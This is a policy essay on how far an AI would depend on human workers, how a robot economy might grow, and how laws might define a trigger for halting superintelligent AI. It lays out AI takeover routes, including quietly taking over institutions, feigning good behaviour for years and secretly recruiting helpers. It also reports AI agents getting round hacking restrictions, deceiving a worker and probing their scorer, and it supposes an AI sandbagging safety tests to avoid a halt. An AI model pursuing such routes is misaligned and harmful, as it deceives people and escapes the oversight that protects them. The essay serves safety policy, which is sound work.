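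Other critics object to how people use the word "intelligence". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book wrongly treats understanding the world and acting on it as one ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), separate "capability" from "power" and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

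The distinction is sound, but Szilard's example supports it less well than it seems to. Szilard was one man, and he wanted the government to have the bomb. Many copies of an AI could run at once. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous simply because they might come to outnumber people and control more resources. Truman's power came from his office, so an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than an institution if it could take control of one.

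### Why dependence might not protect people

The argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI gives one that wants to survive a reason not to do it, but doesn't make it any harder to do. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. It adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power.

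That reply doesn't cover an AI that wrongly believes it can manage alone, or one that obeys a person who doesn't care about surviving. Lee himself expects terrorists and criminals to have AI systems that share their goals. The argument also barely applies to smaller catastrophes, because an attack could kill millions of people and still leave enough workers to run the power grid.

An AI could also take control without becoming independent of human workers. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, allows that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, because the AI would have to coerce or persuade skilled workers all over the world instead of a small group it had chosen.

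But most of those workers might not need persuading. An electrician who repairs a substation doesn't usually ask who owns the data centre it supplies, and would probably keep working as long as the wages arrived. One of Lee's readers gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people pack goods according to a computer's instructions. A rogue AI in control of that computer could send goods anywhere without the staff noticing. Lee replied that he couldn't see how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of toy drones to ruling the world. He has a point about weapons, because workers would recognise them, but they couldn't tell from ordinary maintenance work who benefits from it.

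People may also give AI the machines it lacks. If Anyone Builds It suggests that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots, and notes that the longer AI takes to become highly intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to control. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes enormous pressure on countries to be the first to build a robot economy, because of the wealth and military strength it would bring.

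If an AI wanted to outlive humanity, automating the economy might be harder than killing people. It would have no reason to attack while it still needed people to mine ore and repair power lines. It could instead behave well for years, helping companies design and deploy profitable robots, and this could succeed even if it took 20 years. But a slow takeover also gives people time to notice and change course, which is why Lee finds it less frightening. Dependence on people would then delay a takeover, and how much the delay helped would depend on what people did with it.

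### From directing people to building robots

Forethought, the research organisation, has described how this dependence might end in an "industrial explosion". It has three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People with little training wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks that AI could in theory run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace its workers affordably, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.
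2. **Robots build robots.** Robots take over the mines, power stations and factories, including the factories that make robots. More robots can then build still more robots, so their number grows exponentially.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Microscopic machines build copies of themselves, perhaps much faster than robot factories could.

Dependence on people may increase at first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects that factories might hire more people at the start of the boom, while robots are still scarce.

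Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of the second stage using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He added the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, and in his model replaced the workers with robots and computers. He calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them.

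*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's longer account, gives a maximum growth rate of about 0.56 a year at today's levels of equipment use, which means a doubling time of about 15 months (ln 2 / 0.56 years). Running the equipment at emergency levels raises the rate to 0.79 and cuts the doubling time to about 10.5 months. Binder notes that Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar also arrived at about a year. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

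These rates are based on existing technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder's central estimate with better production methods is four to eight months. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research.

The economy couldn't start growing this fast at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models the change with half of output reinvested, equipment in emergency use and half-year construction delays. In this model, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. In a version without the construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

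Robots pay for themselves quickly in these models. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a payback time of six months for a $100,000 robot. Both figures hold only if the robot can do the job, and Cotra acknowledges that today's humanoids aren't very useful.

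### A worked example

Suppose there are 50,000 robots as capable as skilled workers. (Manufacturers were on course to ship roughly that many humanoids in 2026, but those can do far less.) If their number doubles every T years, then after t years there are:

50,000 × 2^(t ÷ T)

Ten doublings produce 51.2 million robots, which is within the range of Cotra's guess if each robot replaces one person. This growth takes five years if the doubling time T is six months, 10 years if it is one year, and 20 years if it is two years.

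The calculation doesn't account for robots wearing out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates the robots that human-run industry makes from those that other robots help to make, and subtracts losses. The table applies the same idea to the 50,000 robots. It assumes that they could double their number in a year if none wore out, and that a constant fraction wears out each year.

| Average life of a robot | Doubling time after losses | Time to reach 51.2 million |
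|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 1 year | None, because the number falls | Never |

Durability therefore matters a great deal, as Lee insists. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor wouldn't be worth using, however well it moved.

The time needed also depends on how many robots there are at the start. With 5 million robots that never wore out, reaching 51.2 million would take about three years and four months instead of ten years. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. An AI that became superhuman after such a boom would depend on people for much less time than one that became superhuman now.

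The most important assumption is that robots can do every job needed to make and power more robots. If they can't make their own chips, for example, their numbers can grow only as fast as people supply the chips.

### Materials, energy and supply chains

A shortage of metals seems unlikely to stop this growth. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder expects that as the best deposits run out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which would add about eight days to a doubling time of 10 and a half months. One reader objected that gold and silver could be harder to replace. By their rough calculation, extracting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would presumably use less of both as prices rose, but electronics need some gold.

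Energy is a bigger constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would make an automated economy's doubling time closer to two years than one. That would slow growth but not stop it, since doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year.

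Chips are the least certain part of the calculation. Another reader argued that production of the most advanced chips might be very hard to double every year, because the factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. A shortage of chips could still hold back the whole economy if nothing can replace them. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied the problem in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

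Lee adds that machines and textbooks aren't enough to make chips, because thousands of specialists know the settings and faults of particular machines. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and she expects future AI to learn the rest by trial and error. Her argument is weaker for the many less profitable suppliers that chip factories rely on.

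Binder has a good reply to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument is about growth, however, and an economy 20 times larger would still collapse without people if it needed them for one task in 20. Rapid growth in robot numbers could therefore make an AI rich and well armed long before it could do without people.

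### How soon could AI do without people?

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, meaning that if everyone died, AI systems could maintain their machines and keep making copies of themselves. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They partly disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is software, which more capable AI could fix. Binder agrees, and notes that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. Lee also blames hands, batteries and repair costs. He remembers reporting on small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere but hadn't six years later. He expects companies to keep using cheap specialised machines, with a person nearby to do the last 1% of the work.

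Cotra also considers a route that bypasses robots like today's, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Nothing like this exists yet, and Lee suspects it would take decades to develop, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. But Cotra is right that it's hard to rule out, and estimates based on robot hands and factories don't cover it.

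### A scale of physical need

Harms differ in how much physical work they require, so weak manipulation gives much better protection against some than others.

| Physical need | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| No hands | Hacking a power grid | None against the attack itself |
| A few willing people | Making a virus in an existing laboratory | Weak |
| Many people over a long time | Building a large arsenal | Strong if people can recognise the work and refuse |
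| An industry without people | Surviving human extinction | Almost complete for now |

Hacking and AI research don't require better robots. People can limit the damage from hacking by keeping dangerous machinery off the internet and ready for manual control. Lee thinks that even if attacks on infrastructure became 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's existence. That may understate the harm. A hundred attacks, each ten times as large as the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015, would cut power to about 225 million customers in total. Humanity would survive if each outage lasted only a few hours, but people who rely on medical equipment might die.

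If an AI needs only a few people, the obstacles are the helpers' skill and the chance that one of them reports it. Better robots would help the AI a little, but better guidance or access to an automated laboratory would probably help it more. These obstacles could therefore disappear while robots are still clumsy, and nobody can say when. Lee himself finds it conceivable that an AI could trick someone into making a virus. An AI that would still need people afterwards has a reason not to release the virus, but that doesn't protect against an AI, or a person directing one, that isn't concerned about losing those people.

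A secret project is much harder when it needs many people. In the simple recruitment model used earlier, with a 10% chance that a person helps and a 1% chance that they report the request, an AI finds ten helpers before anyone reports it 39% of the time, but 100 helpers only about 0.007% of the time. A hidden arms factory is therefore implausible. The model doesn't apply to an AI that already runs a company or an army, because its workers may see nothing to report. This protection will also weaken as automation reduces the number of people an AI needs. Cotra worries particularly about the point at which a few thousand people would be enough, because an AI might then coerce or win over those it needed.

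Industry cannot yet run without people, and making it do so would take at least several years even if AI could do all human work tomorrow. In Binder's model, the first doubling of energy output alone takes about four years under fairly favourable conditions. If Lee is right about robots, industry will need people for decades. As long as it does, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to keep people alive, though not to leave them in charge.

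Ending this dependence could be dangerous even if AI systems obeyed their owners. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. A state whose robots did all the work and fighting could ignore its people, as some oil-rich governments already do.

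## Should a system that is superhuman only at cognitive work trigger a halt?

An AI with only clumsy robots would struggle to replace people in every mine and factory, but it could still break into computers. People who agree about this can still disagree about when to halt development, because they weigh the two dangers differently and expect different amounts of warning. A government could halt development when a system outperforms people at cognitive work, wait until it can do physical work too, forbid AI to have bodies, or decide based on the damage a system could do, regardless of the kind of task.

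### Halting on cognitive ability alone

The Statement on Superintelligence and the cognitive clause of Sanders and Casar's bill both treat superhuman ability at cognitive work as enough to trigger a halt. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who signed the Statement, defends this position in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a nuclear weapon is only an instrument, while a superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Browne describes superintelligence as far better than people in "every domain", which taken literally includes physical tasks, but an AI could do all three things through a computer.

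Browne also compares the situation with the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about superintelligence, he writes, because leading researchers see no technical way to control AI that is more intelligent than people. Some people inside AI companies agree with him. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future" in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". (Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI.)

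The main objection is that being good at cognitive work doesn't make a system dangerous. It might be brilliant and obedient, and a ban would then destroy a great deal of value for no benefit. Browne answers that nobody could currently tell whether it was obedient. That justifies a ban until somebody can tell, which is roughly what the Statement calls for, but not a permanent one.

### Waiting for robots

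None of the best-known proposals makes physical ability a condition for a halt. Timothy B. Lee's argument about power lines and chip factories comes closest to supporting such a condition, though he doesn't propose any halt trigger.

Someone building on his argument could say that as long as machines can't repair the power grid, an AI that wants to survive needs people alive, so the worst outcome is unlikely. They could add that disembodied systems could meanwhile prove theorems and look for new medicines, and that robots are easier to monitor than software. Robots are made in factories and analysts count them every quarter, whereas a developer may not know what a new model can do until after training and testing it.

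But an AI that needs people alive could still attack a hospital's computers, guide someone through making a virus, or quietly take control of an institution whose staff keep working. A supporter of waiting could reply that each of these dangers needs its own remedy, such as better network security or checks on orders for biological materials, and that halting all advanced AI is excessive. This reply is fair for hacking, where people can often restore what they lose, but much weaker for a pandemic.

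Robots may be hard to stop even though they are easy to see, because by the time they could do most physical work, factory owners would depend on them and lobby to keep them.

### Keeping AI out of bodies

In *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross* (2025), Christopher Butler wants to stop AI from getting any physical abilities. His essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which machines exterminate people once they no longer need them. Butler argues that a superintelligence would first try to gain leverage over people, and that people shouldn't give it any. He also argues that an AI with a body could reproduce in a way nobody could stop.

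His proposed treaty would ban AI from having robot bodies, flying aircraft, or operating vehicles on land or at sea. He is less definite about civilian self-driving cars, which he also writes of regulating. Even the fixed robots on a car assembly line would need strict human control. Such a rule would not restrict mathematics or most medical research, and inspectors could enforce it without deciding what counts as intelligence, because they can usually see whether a machine has wheels or arms.

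However, an AI could still act through networks and people. Butler partly anticipates this, because his treaty would also keep AI away from electricity grids, water, weapons, satellites, communications and other infrastructure. But a rule against giving an AI access doesn't stop it from breaking in, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without permission. The ban would also give up a lot, since driverless trucks and taxis already do useful work.

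Butler's rule makes more sense as an addition to a cognitive trigger. If there were fewer robots, an AI would depend on people for longer, and people would have more time to respond.

### Judging by what a system could do

ControlAI's and MIRI's drafts define superintelligence by its possible effects, as does the disempowerment clause in Sanders and Casar's bill. On this view, there is no need to decide whether a job such as nursing is cognitive work. It also doesn't matter whether a system that could paralyse the police would do so by hacking, deception or sending in robots. Skill at tasks such as writing contracts is no reason to ban a system that couldn't do anything comparable.

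It is hard to prove that a system could overthrow a government, because nobody can let it try. A regulator has to infer the answer from smaller tests, and the developer will dispute the inference. ControlAI deals with this by basing the Home Secretary's emergency orders on precursor skills such as cyberattack. Before issuing an order, the Home Secretary must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect lawful work, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

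That answer is workable, but it makes the law's practical effect depend mostly on the list of skills instead of the outcome definition. An outcome trigger therefore needs a list too, though the list can cover only dangerous skills and not everything people do.

### Does a cognitive bar catch too much?

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "too broad" and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". Gary Marcus is a critic of the AI companies who wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call in a statement that "a more measured approach is necessary".

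The sponsors' summary is even broader than Marcus's description, because it covers systems that merely match people. Whether the leading models of late 2026 already qualify depends largely on which people they are compared with. The entries in the last two columns of this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Ability | Evidence | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with a professional |
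|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance | Ahead | Ahead in at least some research |
| Persuasion by text | AI changed more minds than elite debaters did | Ahead | Ahead |
| Software | Models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Ahead | Level or ahead on many tasks |
| Freelance digital projects | Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% by mid-2026 | Probably ahead | Behind |
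| Reliable visual perception | The five best models averaged 86% on questions people find easy | Behind | Behind |
| Running a small business | Andon Labs' agents lost track of orders and schedules | Unclear | Behind |

A typical adult couldn't produce an architect's drawings or an animated video either, so a score of 15.8% on freelance projects may well be better than most people would manage. Compared with a typical adult, models are ahead in four of the six rows. The rows were chosen for illustration and can't settle the matter, but they show how much the answer depends on a threshold's wording. Today's best models arguably match people in "a broad range" of domains already. They might match a typical adult, though not a professional, in "most" of them. They don't yet outperform everyone at "essentially all cognitive tasks".

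The bill's clause on precursors catches far more. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text as introduced, which defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. This confirms Roll Call's account of a ban on such systems. At least three of the characteristics seem to fit existing models:

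- **Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.** People can argue about whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.
- **Getting round restrictions to hack into computers.** OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can do it, and that they can automate AI research.
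- **Deceiving people.** If the bill's wording is as broad as Casar's description of it, GPT-4 met this test in 2023, when it told a worker that it had a vision impairment.

Reason therefore seems right to complain that the bill would outlaw today's leading AI. Casar is also right that it wouldn't pause all AI, since weaker systems may have none of the six characteristics. The sponsors could add that they meant to catch the leading models, because they believe companies are already losing control of them.

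This breadth matters more in a criminal law than in a research paper. Reason notes that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the sponsors' "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes as forced closure and legal dissolution. A developer who can't tell whether a training run will cross the threshold may have to avoid anything near it.

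Adding physical tasks to the definition of superintelligence would be a poor remedy. None of these three characteristics involves physical ability, so the same models would still be illegal as precursors. The main definition would also stop applying to any system without a body, however far it surpassed people at everything else. Lawmakers could address the complaint more directly by naming the comparison group, raising the required share of tasks, or banning a precursor skill only above a dangerous level.

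### The timing argument

Waiting for physical ability could still be the better policy if it left enough time to act. Let T be the time between a system crossing the cognitive bar and a system crossing the physical bar. Let H be the time a halt takes to work, from the decision to the day the systems actually stop. Waiting is safe only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The harms that need no body are tolerable throughout T.
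2. Somebody foresees the physical crossing at least H ahead.

Suppose T is three years and H is one year. These values are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts. If the cognitive crossing happens in year 0, the physical crossing happens in year 3.

| When the government orders a halt | When the halt works | Time with only the cognitive bar crossed | Time with both bars crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
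| Year −1 | Year 0 | None | None |
| Year 0, at the cognitive crossing | Year 1 | 1 year | None |
| Year 2 | Year 3 | 3 years | None |
| Year 3, at the physical crossing | Year 4 | 3 years | 1 year |

A government that plans to stop just before AI crosses the physical threshold must give the order in year 2, before any robot has met the standard, because waiting for one to do so would make the halt a year late. It would therefore be acting on a forecast, just like a government that halts earlier.

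The cognitive trigger would also come too late to prevent all exposure. A halt takes a year to work, so people would spend that year with a system that was already superhuman at cognitive work. Avoiding this requires ordering the halt before a system crosses either threshold, which is a good argument for triggers based on precursor skills.

The government could also order the halt too late if it overestimates the gap. Suppose it expects a gap of three years and gives the order two years after the cognitive crossing. If the real gap is 18 months, the order comes six months after the physical crossing, and the halt takes effect 18 months after that crossing. To be safe, the government should subtract H from the shortest gap it considers plausible. If that gap is one year, it has to give the order at the cognitive crossing, so the physical bar doesn't let it wait any longer.

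Forecasts are unlikely to be accurate to within a year, since the median date by which AI could do every task moved by 13 years between two AI Impacts surveys. The cognitive crossing may itself shrink the gap, since a superhuman AI researcher could work on software for robots. If Lee is right about hands, motors and repair costs, T could instead be decades, and the second condition would be easy to meet.

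H may also be longer than a year. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a particular developer to stop at once, but not until three months after Parliament had passed the law. Without a law, the delay is open-ended. A March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes a 2023 open letter asking companies to pause immediately for at least six months. Three years after the letter, neither the United States nor Britain had imposed a pause. An order in one country also doesn't stop copies of a model running in another.

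The first condition is harder to meet, even if T is long and forecasters are good. For three years, disembodied systems could attack networks, speed up AI research and advise people in laboratories, and a longer gap would prolong this. Gizmodo reports that Sanders and Casar pointed to the August 2026 announcement of the first AI-generated synthetic virus as a sign that development had already gone too far. A government could reasonably wait only if it had separate protections against these harms and good evidence that they worked, because the limits of robots wouldn't prevent them.

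### What an early halt would cost

Halting when AI passes the cognitive threshold, instead of waiting for the physical one, would mean losing up to three years of whatever a superhuman disembodied system could produce. Casar himself hopes that AI will lead to "medical breakthroughs", and if a treatment arrives three years late, some people will die before they can receive it. People would keep the models they already had, so the loss would be limited to what the superhuman system could do beyond those models.

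Let B be the benefit of using the system for a year, C the cost of a catastrophe it might cause without a body, and p the chance of that catastrophe during T. If an early halt would prevent the catastrophe and smaller harms don't matter, halting early is worthwhile when:

p × C > T × B

Suppose the harm from the catastrophe would equal 300 years of benefits. With T at three years, an early halt is worthwhile if p is above 1%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, C is so large that almost any probability seems to justify a halt. Critics distrust this reasoning because it could justify banning many other things, and Marcus complains that the bill focuses on hypothetical future risks and neglects present ones. The formula is more informative for large but limited disasters, where people can at least debate the numbers.

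A country that halts alone gives up just as much for less safety. If the halt removes only a quarter of the risk because developers elsewhere continue, the break-even probability in the example rises from 1% to 4%. Marcus thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee "leaving the US behind", and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but according to Stan the pause would start at once.

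The three-year figure also assumes that the government would have halted development anyway when AI crossed the threshold for physical tasks. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, whose cost would keep rising until Congress repealed it. Marcus prefers a rule proposed by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the leading ones in software, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" once they had convinced a capable independent authority that they could control those systems. This gives companies a reason to work on control, and Aguirre's criteria don't include physical skill.

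### Four wordings and three systems

Three invented systems show how much the wording matters:

- **Desk** outperforms everyone at all work that people do through a computer. It has no helpers and no robots.
- **Foreman** is the same system with money to hire people and a fleet of ordinary robots.
- **Hands** controls robots that grasp and assemble things better than any person, but it reasons worse than most adults.

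| Wording of the trigger | Desk | Foreman | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at all cognitive tasks | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in a broad range of domains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can neutralise the armed forces, government or police | Probably | More probably | Perhaps, if a person directs it |
| Outperforms people at every task, including physical ones | No | No | No |

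The doubt about Desk in the first row comes from cognitive tasks that people must do in person, such as arguing a case in a courtroom. A strict official could say that Desk has never argued in a courtroom, though a sensible one would probably have it argue the case over a video link and count that. Foreman could send somebody to court with an earpiece.

Desk and Foreman both meet the "broad range" wording, but much weaker systems would too, perhaps including some that exist now. The two cognitive wordings give similar results in the table only because Desk is so capable. A trigger based on a broad range of cognitive tasks could take effect years earlier than one based on all of them.

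Whether Desk can neutralise the authorities depends partly on the authorities themselves. It might be able to neutralise an army that sends all its orders through ordinary computers, but not one with isolated networks and paper maps. The same model could therefore be illegal in one country and legal in another, or become legal when the army improved its security. This is sensible in principle, since better security reduces the danger, but it makes the law hard for a developer to apply.

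Foreman could do damage in more ways than Hands, though ControlAI's definition of superintelligence doesn't specify whether the acts of people a system hires count as its own. Hands couldn't plan a coup, but a general who commanded thousands of its robots might still use them to overpower a police force, and the definition doesn't require a system to act on its own initiative. A court would have to decide whether to attribute the police's defeat to the capabilities of Hands or to the general.

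None of the three systems meets the threshold if it includes every physical task. Desk can't lay bricks, and Hands can't do the cognitive work. Foreman can hire the world's best bricklayer, but even if its employees' work counts as its own, it would only equal the best bricklayer, not outperform them, and its robots are worse. If the wording were "match" instead of "outperform", Foreman could meet the threshold by hiring the best person for every job.

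That gap is serious, because Foreman might be able to overthrow a government long before it could outperform people at every manual trade. Butler's rule gives almost the opposite result. It would stop Hands and take away Foreman's robots, but it would allow Desk as long as nobody connected it to infrastructure.

### Writing the trigger

Legislators who want a cognitive trigger should state explicitly that physical tasks don't count. The existing performance definitions only imply this through the word "cognitive", so a developer could argue that a system without a body isn't superhuman. One extra sentence would prevent that argument: "A system may meet this definition whether or not it can perform any physical task." The law should also specify how it treats borderline work such as driving and surgery.

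The law should count what a system can do through people and machines as well as directly. ControlAI's rule about human helpers applies to precursor skills, and legislators could extend it to the definition of superintelligence by adding that a system may act "directly, through machines, or through people acting at its direction". The definition should mention machines because ControlAI's rule refers only to people.

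Skilled helpers make this harder to draft. If an AI hires an electrician and only says where the socket should go, the electrician supplies most of the skill. ControlAI's draft probably still counts the work as the AI's, because the electrician only has to follow the AI's directions, even if the electrician controls the details. That seems right for a dangerous project, which is equally dangerous whoever supplies the skill. But almost any AI with a bank account could then be credited with the abilities of everyone it might hire. A drafter could limit this by counting only the kinds of help a system has shown it can get.

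Hands is a reason to add a separate physical trigger. Its robots could help someone build an industry that no longer needed workers, yet a trigger worded around cognitive work would never apply to Hands. The physical trigger could depend on the share of steps in making and repairing robots that robots can do without people. It could lead at first to inspections or limits on the number of robots, and to a halt only at a much higher share. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could add robot-building to the list of precursor skills if Parliament approved. One skill already on the list covers robots, but only as an example of technology that presents a substantial risk.

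The two triggers should be joined by "or", so that either is enough. With "and", the law would wait for robots after all.

### Testing with people as hands

ControlAI's draft lets inspectors require access to any AI system, operate it themselves, and bar the developer from watching or keeping the details of the test. S. 2938 similarly calls for third-party assessments and blind evaluations, according to LegisLetter. This secrecy addresses part of Marcus's worry about benchmarks, since a company can't train a model to pass or fail a test it has never seen. But a test of a model by itself can still miss what the model could do with helpers.

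Inspectors could use these powers to measure how well a system works through people:

1. They choose a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, such as growing safe cells or assembling an unfamiliar machine.
2. They recruit both novices and skilled workers.
3. They assign each person at random to one of three groups. The AI directs one group through a camera and an earpiece, a human expert directs another in the same way, and the third has only the internet.
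4. They compare how many people in each group finish, how long they take, and how often a worker has to correct the instructions.

The group with a human expert shows how much good direction can achieve, so inspectors can tell whether workers failed because the AI advised them poorly or because nobody could teach the task remotely. In separate trials, inspectors could connect the AI to robots, or give it only money and see whether it finds suitable workers.

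These trials need more people when few can finish the task without AI. In Active Site's laboratory study, only 6.6% of the participants without AI finished the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate by the usual statistical standard. If 30% of people could finish the task unaided, about 40 per group would be enough to detect a doubling.

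A good result would be strong evidence of an ability, but a poor one might not mean the ability is missing. The workers might be careless, or the system might recognise the test and hold back. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to learn how their scorer worked, and an AI that wanted to avoid a halt would have a reason to fail. Volunteers in a safety test are unlikely to call the police about a strange request, so a trial like this can measure how well an AI guides people but not whether it could keep a dangerous project secret.
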